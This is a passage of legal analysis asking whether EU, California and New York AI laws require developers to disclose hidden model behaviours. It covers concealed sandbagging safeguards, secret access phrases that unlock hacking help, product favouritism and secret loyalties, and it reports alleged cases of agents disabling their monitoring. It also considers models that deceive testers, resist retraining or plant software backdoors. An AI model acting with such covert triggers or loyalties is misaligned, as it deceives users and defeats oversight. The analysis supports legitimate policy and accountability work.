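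Deliberately weak help with weapons work is an unhelpful response that the developer trained into the model for safety, so it is hard to see how a signatory could leave it out of a list that must contain every mitigation. The examples in Measure 5.1 are not a complete list, and a safeguard still counts as one when it is disguised. The signatory would therefore gain little by arguing that the Code was written with openly unhelpful responses in mind, such as a reply that gives only general information and says so.

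How much the signatory has to say is still arguable. "We trained the model to be less helpful with weapons" describes the mitigation but omits the most important fact about it, which is that the model hides it from the user. Other parts of the Code make that omission difficult to defend. Mitigations must be robust against people who try to get round them, and the report has to explain how they achieve this. This safeguard is robust largely because the user doesn't know that the model is holding back, so a proper explanation would have to mention the concealment. So would a proper account of the safeguard's limitations, because a chemist with a legitimate question may get a bad answer without any warning, and the safeguard loses much of its value once people know about it.

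The safeguard can also distort the results of the developer's own tests. Signatories must use evaluation methods that minimise deception by the model, including sandbagging, where a model performs worse than it could because it is being tested. A model with the concealed safeguard sandbags whenever a tester's question looks like weapons work. A developer that tested only this version might wrongly conclude that the model contained little knowledge of weapons. Measure 7.3 also matters here because it requires a comparison between the risks with mitigations in place and the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The AI Office could not interpret a large gap between the two without knowing what the safeguard does.

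If the Model Report is still too general, the AI Office can ask for more. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations and to provide it on request. They must retain this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of key decisions in their work on systemic risk, which would include the decision to mislead suspected weapons builders instead of refusing their requests.

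These provisions also apply to the access phrase. Measure 5.1 lists limiting access to vetted users as a mitigation, so a developer could present the phrase as a way of doing this and would then have to report it as a mitigation. If the developer instead named the model's refusal to help with hacking as the mitigation, the phrase would be a limitation of that mitigation, since anyone who learned it could switch the refusal off. Either way, the developer has to disclose the mechanism if the abilities that the phrase unlocks are relevant to systemic risk. A developer would have no more duty to report a phrase that unlocks only a more informal tone than to report an ownership mark.

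### Which systemic risk does a secret loyalty create?

Signatories must also describe the model's "propensities", which Appendix 1 of the Code explains as inclinations or tendencies to exhibit certain behaviours. That explanation does not require the model to exhibit the behaviour all the time. A model that deceives users only when an executive's interests are at stake still has a tendency to deceive, and the appendix gives a tendency to manipulate or deceive as an example of a propensity that can be a source of systemic risk.

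Another example on the list, "misalignment with human intent", is an imperfect fit for a secretly loyal model, because such a model does exactly what somebody intended. If the company arranged the loyalty, the model is aligned with its developer and defeats the intentions of its users. This does not matter much for the secret loyalty, since the list isn't exhaustive, but it suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly about models that go wrong by accident.

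The description of propensities only has to be "high-level", so a signatory could try to comply by writing that the model may sometimes give biased or unreliable answers, which is true of almost every language model. To require more detail, the AI Office would need to show that the loyalty contributes to a systemic risk. Measure 7.3 requires a description of each systemic risk and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable.

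The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the most likely to cover the behaviour. It includes risks from "enabling the strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, when the targets are large numbers of people or people who make important decisions. The Code gives particular weight to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A model that quietly favours one government when millions of people ask about a war fits this description closely. So does a model that gives ministers skewed advice about regulating its maker.

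The Code's definition does not exempt manipulation by the developer. Although the word "enabling" might suggest a concern with outsiders who use the model to manipulate others, a developer that builds a secretly loyal model also enables the beneficiary to manipulate people. The more serious problem is that a loyalty can work without changing anybody's beliefs. For example, a model could serve a foreign state by inserting a weakness into a company's software so that the state can get in later. That loyalty would instead fall under the cyber offence category, if the resulting attacks could be large and sophisticated enough.

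CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting at which a joint taskforce of the AI Office and the signatories considered how companies should identify harmful manipulation scenarios. A company writing such scenarios will naturally imagine a propagandist or a fraudster using its model, and it would need more candour to write one in which the company itself is the manipulator.

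On a strict reading, a secretly loyal model does not involve loss of control, because one group of humans has taken control from the rest. The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and says that it may emerge from deception, power-seeking or resistance to changes in the model's goals. A secretly loyal model may well deceive and seek power, but the beneficiary can still direct it, and if the company arranged the loyalty, the company's engineers can probably remove it. The definition fits much better if the model schemes to protect its loyalty and resists retraining, as in the sophisticated version that Banerjee and Aarne describe, because even the beneficiary might then be unable to change it.

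Besides the four named risks, signatories must look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include risks to democratic processes and risks from "concentration of power". This last phrase is the closest the EU instruments come to describing a secret loyalty. A model used across the economy that covertly serves one executive or one state would give that person or state influence they had not gained through an election or contract.

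The broad headings, however, are less demanding than the four named risks. A signatory must treat the named risks as systemic for every model. Any other risk counts only if the signatory's own analysis finds that it meets the Act's definition, including the requirement that it be specific to highly capable models. A crude loyalty that only makes a model praise one politician might not meet that requirement, since a weak model could do the same. A model needs advanced capabilities to recognise opportunities to act on a loyalty across many kinds of work and to hide it from testers, so a loyalty of that kind should meet the requirement. In cases of doubt, signatories must interpret the appendix in good faith and consider how probable and how severe the harm is. A signatory would find it difficult to conclude in good faith that a covert loyalty to a state in a widely used model was too minor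 to report.

Once a signatory identifies the loyalty as a risk, Measure 4.2 allows it to release the model only if the systemic risks are acceptable, and Measure 7.2 requires it to explain to the AI Office why they are. It is hard to imagine a convincing explanation for a model that covertly serves a foreign government. In practice, the signatory would have to either remove the loyalty before release or submit a misleading report.

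### Influence over the release, and influence over the design

Two measures cover outside influence on a developer's decision to proceed with a model, and they might at first seem to cover a loyalty or an access phrase that a government had requested. Measure 1.1 requires a signatory's safety and security framework to describe whether and how input from external actors, including governments, influences that decision. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to state whether such input informed the decision in the particular case.

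Both measures concern the decision to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model after the signatory has considered the risks. They do not cover who influenced the model's behaviour. If an intelligence agency asked for an access phrase but left the release decision entirely to the company, the company could truthfully report that no outsider had informed its decision to proceed. It could not truthfully report this if the agency had agreed to the release only on condition that the phrase was included, although it could describe the agency's involvement without mentioning that condition.

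Neither measure helps if the beneficiary is one of the company's executives, because an executive is not an external actor. The Code requires signatories to describe in some detail the people inside the company who are responsible for managing risk, but not to state whose wishes shaped the model's behaviour. A signatory has to disclose an outside request only indirectly, by describing the resulting behaviour.

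### Verdicts on the five cases

Neither the AI Office nor a court has ruled on how these measures apply to hidden behaviour. For a developer that has signed the safety and security chapter, the most plausible readings are:

| Test case | Must the Model Report describe it? | Wording that fits best | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed safeguard | Yes | "All safety mitigations implemented" | Whether the developer must say that the weak answers look like honest attempts |
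| Ownership mark | Probably not | How the developer intends the model to operate | It has no real connection with systemic risk |
| Access phrase | Yes, but without the phrase itself | Refusal topics; limitations of safety mitigations | Whether the abilities it unlocks matter to systemic risk |
| Product favouritism | Arguable, but probably not for an ordinary commercial slant | Principles the model should follow | Whether a specification must cover behaviour that poses little systemic risk |
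| Secret loyalty | Yes, on the better reading, if the company arranged it | Priorities among principles and instructions; harmful manipulation; concentration of power | Which systemic risk a particular loyalty creates |

The cases rank in almost the reverse of their order under Article 53, where product favouritism was the easiest and the concealed safeguard the hardest. For the Model Report, the safeguard is the clearest case because the Code calls for every mitigation, and product favouritism is doubtful because the Code concentrates on systemic risk. A developer of a model with systemic risk has both sets of duties, so it can't leave product favouritism out of its technical documentation merely because the Model Report may not require it.

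The duty falls on the company, as it does under Article 53. If an executive acting alone arranged the loyalty, the company could truthfully state in its Model Report what it intended and still give the AI Office a false picture of the model.

### Changes and incidents after release

A developer might add a trigger to a model that is already on the market. Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. A material change in the model's capabilities or propensities is one example. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before it releases the changed model. A secret loyalty or a new access phrase for hacking would probably require an update, but an ownership mark would not.

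The same measure covers behaviour that a developer discovers in its own model. If staff find an unreported loyalty, the earlier risk assessment is probably wrong, and the developer must correct it within a reasonable time. The developer then has five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed update.

Discovering a hidden behaviour is not in itself a serious incident, because Commitment 9 covers incidents that have done certain kinds of harm. Signatories must submit an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The time runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of involvement is enough to require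 a report.

An access phrase that leaks online would therefore not have to be reported as a serious incident until, for example, somebody used it in a serious cyberattack. A loyalty that made a recruitment tool reject opponents of a government could have to be reported sooner, because it might breach rules against discrimination. Commercial favouritism would rarely qualify, since buying a slightly worse product is not serious harm to property.

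After an incident, the signatory may have to reveal more about the trigger than it did in the Model Report. The incident report must include a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the harm, the factors behind them and the inputs used. If typing a particular phrase caused the harm, that phrase is one of the inputs. Signatories report this information to the best of their knowledge and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

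### What a signature changes

All of this depends on a voluntary code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI is therefore committed to the Model Report but not to the Model Documentation Form, and must show in some other way that it meets the duties in Article 53. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

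The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and that signatories will benefit from increased trust. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

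But following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. A signatory could follow Chan's reading, leave a behaviour out of its specification and still face the argument that it had failed to assess a systemic risk as Article 55 requires. Conversely, a signatory that omitted an ownership mark might fall short of the literal wording of Measure 7.1 without clearly breaching any duty in Article 55.

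Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission expects them to report the measures they have taken and explain why these are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. Meta could decide not to write a model specification, but it would then have to explain how the AI Office could judge its safeguards without one. But a gap analysis compares procedures, so a company could complete one without describing any particular behaviour of its model. For a non-signatory whose model has a secret loyalty, the main duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55, which the company could not honestly do while ignoring the loyalty.

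The Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time and would then be in the same position.

In either case, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The organisations point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as claims about computing power and evaluation results. A model specification would be harder to verify than either of these, because it states what the developer intended.

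## Does California's law require the behaviour to be disclosed?

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a few basic facts about each model, and a large developer must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer can usually leave out a trigger that fits neither category. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, does not require developers to describe how they intend their models to behave, whereas signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office a model specification.

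The law is narrow partly for political reasons. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the replacement in *SB 53* (2025), shortly before the governor signed it. The committee called the new bill "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Legislators had by then dropped a requirement for independent audits.

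### The transparency report

Only two of the seven basic items in the transparency report that accompanies each new frontier model could cover a trigger: the model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". The other five are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, and the kinds of output it produces.

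A use is something people do with a model, such as translating a contract, while a conditional behaviour is something the model does, often without the user's knowledge. If a model slants its shopping advice towards its developer's products, shopping advice is the use and the slant is how the model carries it out. A developer that lists "shopping advice" has therefore answered the question about uses without mentioning the slant, even though a shopper would much rather know about it.

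The access phrase best fits SB 53's requirement to disclose intended uses. If a developer gives a government customer the phrase for use in hacking operations, hacking is one of the model's intended uses. The EU's Model Documentation Form covers only uses the provider specified in its own materials. SB 53 has no such limit, so a developer should list hacking even if its sales pages never mention it, though the developer would not have to mention the phrase.

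SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a federal agency's contract requires the developer to keep the arrangement secret, the developer could argue that it must omit the use altogether.

The requirement to report restrictions on use is less likely to lead to disclosure. A developer could publish a rule against hacking and exempt the few customers who have the phrase. The words "generally applicable" suggest that the report covers standard terms, not special terms for individual customers, so the developer could leave the exemption out. The concealed safeguard is also outside this item, because giving bad answers to people who ignore a restriction such as "You may not use this model for weapons work" is a way of enforcing the restriction, not a restriction itself.

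The ownership mark and the secret loyalty could count as uses only on a strained reading. A developer does intend to use its secret phrase to identify stolen copies, and an executive who arranges a loyalty is, in a sense, using the model to gain influence. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes, and its opening findings mention accountability and public trust. But if these behaviours counted, any behaviour with a purpose would be a use, and the item would in effect require a full model specification. The surrounding items, such as languages and release date, suggest something much simpler. Under SB 53, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, which implies that they may disclose only the listed items.

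A developer that adds a trigger after release must publish a new report only if it deploys a "substantially modified version" of the model. SB 53 does not define that term and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. A developer whose test is a large gain in capability could add any of the five behaviours without publishing anything new, though an access phrase that unlocks much stronger abilities might require a new report.

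### What large developers must add

A large frontier developer must also publish a frontier AI framework explaining its approach to ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations and reviews them before release, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework describes procedures for all of the developer's frontier models, so it would rarely describe the behaviour of one model. A developer with a concealed safeguard could fairly describe its approach by writing that it trains its models to withhold dangerous help.

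One of the ten topics the framework must cover is how the developer protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification" by internal or external parties. This does not cover the secret loyalty if the company itself decided to install it, because the modification was then authorised.

As METR points out, the commitments in a framework are legally binding. If a developer writes that it will test every model for hidden behaviours and publish the results, it has to do so. But SB 53 doesn't require such a promise, and a developer with something to hide will avoid making one. How detailed the frameworks should be is one of the choices California has yet to make as it implements the law, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a multi-author report for the Carnegie Endowment.

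Large developers must also summarise four things in the transparency report: the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under the framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework. If the framework commits the developer to mitigating weapons risk, a concealed safeguard belongs in the last of these, because training the model to give weak answers is a step towards mitigating that risk. But the summary can be brief, and "We trained the model to limit its help with weapons" probably satisfies the wording. By contrast, a signatory of the EU Code has to describe every mitigation and its limitations.

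The wording on capabilities also limits what these summaries cover. A framework must say how the developer judges whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A secret loyalty is a disposition, and a model with one may have the same capabilities as an otherwise identical model without it. Under SB 53, a developer could assess what its model can do without considering whose interests it would favour. That would be a poor assessment of risk, but the statute sets no minimum standard for assessments. The EU Code separately requires signatories to describe propensities as well.

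A company might use a model only internally, to write its own code or help train its next model. Such a model has not been deployed and needs no transparency report. The developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. An internal model with a secret loyalty could do great damage, for instance by passing the loyalty on to its successor. But the summary only has to cover assessments the developer has made, so it would not include a loyalty that those assessments did not cover.

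### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All of these extra duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only foreseeable and material risks. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion, in one incident to which the model materially contributes. The incident must also follow one of three pathways, in which the model:

- (A) gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
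- (B) carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, without meaningful human oversight or supervision;
- (C) evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes several kinds of risk from its definition of catastrophic risk. One is risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A concealed safeguard that spoils answers found in any chemistry textbook would therefore have little to do with catastrophic risk. Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

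The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" matters most for the access phrase. If a US intelligence agency lawfully uses the phrase to attack a foreign network, the developer can ignore that risk in its assessments, but not the risk that the phrase leaks and criminals use it. The exclusion might also cover a loyalty to the federal government, if the model's actions for the government were lawful. It would not cover a loyalty to a foreign state, to California or to one of the developer's executives.

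A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as loss of property, although losing other intangible property, such as money in an account, does.

### An election, a market and a power grid

Suppose a widely used model is secretly loyal to a politician. In the weeks before an election, it gives millions of undecided voters slightly slanted answers, and the politician wins narrowly. Nobody dies and no property is lost, so the risk is not catastrophic under SB 53. The harm also accumulates over millions of conversations, so it is hard to describe as a single incident.

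The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned the legislature about this sort of influence. It wrote that large parts of the population could become susceptible to "the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors", and that people who control powerful AI systems might use them to spread propaganda. The definition includes neither risk. This makes it difficult to argue that a court should read them in, though it doesn't prove that legislators deliberately rejected them.

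Similarly, if the loyalty leads the model to talk investors out of buying a competitor's shares, and the competitor loses $5 billion in market value, the loss does not count because the definition excludes lost equity value. But a model that manages payments for large companies could meet the definition if it tricks them into transferring more than $1 billion to its beneficiary in a single incident, because pathway (B) includes "theft by false pretense".

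Suppose an electricity company uses the model to maintain its software, and the model is loyal to a foreign state. The model secretly inserts a security flaw into the control system. The state later uses it to cut the power, and more than 50 people are seriously injured. This meets the threshold for harm, and two of the pathways could apply.

Pathway (B) applies if inserting the weakness is a cyberattack or part of one. SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack". The developer might reply that there was human oversight because the electricity company's engineers reviewed the code, but that oversight was hardly "meaningful" if the model hid what the code did. Pathway (C) arguably fits better because it includes evading the control of the user, whereas the EU Code's definition of loss of control doesn't mention users. A model that pretends to follow the electricity company's instructions while working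 for somebody else has evaded its user's control in the ordinary sense, even if its developer can still control it. A developer could respond that SB 53's phrase is meant for models that resist shutdown or escape from their computers, and the Assembly committee's examples of loss of control mostly involve models acting against the people in charge of them.

Whether pathway (B) applies depends on how the beneficiary uses the model. If the state's hackers plan the attack themselves and use the loyal model only as an expert assistant, a human is supervising its conduct, so pathway (B) does not apply. SB 53 counts expert assistance with weapons but not with hacking. For the same reason, an access phrase that unlocks help with hacking falls within pathway (B) only if there is a foreseeable risk that the model will carry out an attack largely by itself. That risk is realistic for the most capable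 models in 2026. In November the California Attorney General alleged that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face with no person directing them.

SB 53 requires the developer to summarise the assessments it made under its own framework. Even in the power grid example, the developer doesn't have to publicly state outright that the model is loyal to a foreign state. If it knows about the loyalty and leaves it out of those assessments, the rule on false and misleading statements is more relevant.

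### When does silence mislead?

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about following their frameworks. The ban is not limited to the documents that SB 53 requires, so it should also cover blog posts, interviews and letters to the Office of Emergency Services.

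A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue can comply by publishing the seven basic items and staying silent about risk, because silence is not a statement. A large developer must publish the results of its risk assessments, so it cannot stay silent. If it knows that its model is loyal to a foreign state but writes that the model poses little risk of an autonomous cyberattack, the statement is misleading because it omits the loyalty, even if the company's tests did give that result.

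The concealed safeguard can mislead readers similarly, because it lowers the model's scores on tests of weapons knowledge. A developer that publishes a low score without saying that the safeguard lowered it leads readers to underestimate the risk from stolen weights, since a thief could remove the safeguard. The developer would break the rule more plainly by claiming that the model refuses all requests for this knowledge, because the model never refuses.

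The developer might invoke the exception for statements made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", arguing that it misled readers to protect the public. SB 53 does not define good faith, so the argument has some chance of succeeding. However, the law lets developers redact details to protect public safety, so the developer will find it difficult to show that publishing a false statement was reasonable when it could lawfully have withheld the information.

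Suppose the developer publicly claims that its model has no hidden loyalties. The claim clearly breaks the rule if the developer knows of a loyalty that could lead to an attack like the one on the power grid, because the claim is false and conceals a catastrophic risk. If the loyalty only affects elections, the claim is still false, but it is less clear that it breaks the rule, because the developer can argue that the claim is not "about" catastrophic risk.

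The answer could depend on where the claim appears. On a page that advertises the model as politically neutral, the claim does not concern mass casualties. In a published risk assessment, as evidence that the model won't evade human control, it is a statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. It is probably also material, because a reader who learned that the company had trained its model to hide an interest from testers would trust the rest of the assessment less. SB 53 does not define "materially", so a court would have to decide.

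Careful wording will not always help a company. If it installed a hidden loyalty and its tests missed it, the statement "We tested for hidden loyalties and found none" may be literally true but is still misleading. If the company's leaders don't know about the loyalty, their denial may be honest, but whether it is also reasonable depends on how hard they looked.

### Deceiving the developer

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

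1. unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

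The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, so they exclude many worrying episodes. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California's Attorney General says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. A loss of control can count as the third kind of incident only if it injures someone.

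On its plain wording, the fourth kind of incident does not cover a secret loyalty that the developer arranged, however dangerous the loyalty is. This kind comes closest, because it requires no injury and is the only one that mentions deception. But the model must use deception against the frontier developer to subvert its controls, and SB 53 defines the frontier developer as the person who trains the model, in practice a company. If that company installed the loyalty, the model deceives users on the company's behalf and the controls work as intended, so the model has nothing to subvert.

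SB 53's reporting duty could apply if an executive arranged the loyalty without the company's knowledge, because the model would then be deceiving the company's monitors. The case is harder if senior management knows about the loyalty but the safety team, which runs the monitoring, does not. The model would be deceiving the safety team, but the company could argue that it cannot be the victim of a deception its own management ordered. SB 53 does not settle whether that argument would succeed, but a court might reject it because it would make the most deliberate deceptions the least reportable, and the law is supposed to be interpreted liberally.

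The law also makes an exception for deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This makes sense for ordinary safety research that tests whether a model will lie. But a company that finds a secret loyalty with a purpose-built test may have no incident to report until the model deceives its monitors outside such a test. A model that hides its loyalty during a routine coding test would not fall under the exception, because nobody designed that test to provoke deception.

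The drafters seem to have had in mind models that deceive on their own initiative. OpenAI described something close to that in October 2026. It reported that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

If the other behaviours cause an incident, the developer need not say much about what triggered them. The Office's reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. A developer could therefore report that someone used its model in a devastating cyberattack without mentioning that the attacker had typed an access phrase, as long as this omission did not make the report misleading. The EU Code, by contrast, requires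 a root cause analysis that includes the inputs that led to the harm.

### Verdicts on the five cases

These are the most plausible readings for a large frontier developer that arranged the behaviour itself:

| Test case | Must the developer publish it? | Must the developer tell an authority? | Statement most likely to break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed safeguard | Only in general terms, as a step taken against weapons risk | No | That the model refuses weapons requests, or that low test scores show it lacks the knowledge |
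| Ownership mark | No | No | None that is likely |
| Access phrase | The intended use, on the better reading, but not the phrase | Only if it leads to a critical safety incident, or an assessment of internal use covers it | That nobody can get the model to carry out cyberattacks |
| Product favouritism | No | No | None under SB 53 |
| Secret loyalty | No, unless a risk assessment covers it or leaving it out would mislead | Only if it causes a listed harm, or an assessment of internal use covers it | That the model has no hidden loyalties, if the real one could lead to a listed harm |

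California's law does not require a developer to disclose product favouritism, which is the clearest case. The EU's technical documentation probably has to include it, so a company that sells the same model in both places could have to record the slant for the AI Office without having to disclose it in California. The access phrase is the most doubtful case, because the answer depends on whether a secret customer's purpose counts as an "intended use" of the model. If the phrase unlocks something harmless, the developer could truthfully say that it has no separate use to list.

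### Penalties and enforcement in 2026

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million during negotiations. For a company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that repeats one false sentence in ten reports has committed one violation or ten.

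Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty applies only to large developers. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. According to the National Law Review, private parties have no right to sue over non-compliance with the act.

The first public accusation came within weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The dispute concerned whether OpenAI had kept its promises, which an outsider can check only when the promises are public. A watchdog could make a similar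 accusation about any of the five behaviours only if the developer had publicly promised not to install it.

The state's biggest case so far relies on older laws. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that he had demanded more information from OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, much less than SB 53 allows, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.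 No court has ruled on the claims yet.

The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, with no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The state argues, among other things, that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. The same kind of argument could apply to a company that presents its model's shopping advice as neutral after training it to favour the company's products, or that falsely denies its model is loyal to a politician. SB 53 does not prevent such claims, because its duties add to those in other laws. But someone must discover the deception before bringing a claim, and a subpoena may not be enough to reveal it. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a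 few dozen messages.

Private groups are also suing under the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profit organisations ask a San Francisco court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. That law covers "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff could try to use it against a developer that had broken SB 53, including a smaller developer exempt from SB 53's own penalty. The developer would reply that legislators left enforcement to the Attorney General, and a court would have to decide whether that choice restricts only claims for the $1 million penalty or every lawsuit based on the act.

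## What does New York's law add?

For most hidden behaviours, New York's RAISE Act leads to the same result as SB 53. The two laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident the same way, require the same contents in transparency reports and ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act differs in its wording of the framework duty, its treatment of federal contracts and its deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an office that can make rules, and large developers must disclose their ownership to that office.

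### Two versions of the act

Readers should check which version of the RAISE Act a summary describes, because the law was amended after it was signed. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum complaining that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March.

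The New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. Much of the new article comes from California's law, but it keeps several provisions that New York's lawmakers had approved earlier, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Many summaries date from the months between the two signatures, including one on JD Supra that relies on the original December text. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act: What Frontier Model Developers Need To Know* combines the new revenue threshold with duties from the original. Signs of the original text include "critical harm" instead of "catastrophic risk", "safety and security protocol" instead of "framework", and a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured instead of more than 50.

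### Two results that differ from California's

Commentators disagree about whether New York's framework must be more detailed than California's. METR says it must, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two frameworks identical, and Wiley says in its alert that the laws use the same language.

The statutes show that METR is right, though the difference is small. California requires a framework describing how the developer "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the same ten. The amendment otherwise follows California's law closely, so the extra words are unlikely to be an accident. They probably come from the original bill, which, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, required developers to describe many parts of their safety policies "in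 detail".

The extra detail New York requires matters most for the concealed safeguard, because one of the ten topics is how the developer applies mitigations against catastrophic risk. In California, "we train our models to withhold dangerous help with weapons" is a fair description of an approach. New York requires a detailed account of how the developer handles the risk, and that sentence is hardly one, because it leaves out whether the models refuse or mislead. New York also defines the framework as a set of "technical and organizational protocols", so a developer can't easily claim that it covers only committees and sign-off procedures.

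A developer could still reply that the framework covers all its frontier models and need not explain a technique used in only one. That reply is reasonable for a single experimental safeguard, but much weaker if the developer regularly misleads suspected weapons builders. In that case, the developer probably has to mention the practice in its New York framework, although it may redact that passage to protect public safety.

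Disclosure duties for the access phrase can also differ between the two states, because New York's act has no equivalent of California's exception for federal contracts. Suppose a federal agency uses the phrase for hacking, and its contract requires the developer to keep that use secret. In California, the developer could argue that it must leave the use out of its transparency report. In New York, if hacking counts as an intended use, the developer has to include it and then redact it, either for national security or to comply with federal law. A reader might then learn from the description of the redaction that the report omits something, and investigators could ask for the full text, which the developer has to keep.

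Whether a secret customer's purpose is an "intended use" is as doubtful in New York as in California. It may be slightly more doubtful in New York because its act, unlike California's, does not require courts to interpret it liberally. The other three test cases have the same result in both states.

### Seventy-two hours

A developer in New York has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. National Law Review warns companies not to assume that they can finish investigating before they report.

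New York's shorter deadline does not make more behaviours reportable. As in California, a company that arranged a secret loyalty itself has nothing to report until the loyalty causes one of the listed harms. The deadline matters when an executive arranged the loyalty alone and the company's monitors catch the model deceiving them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

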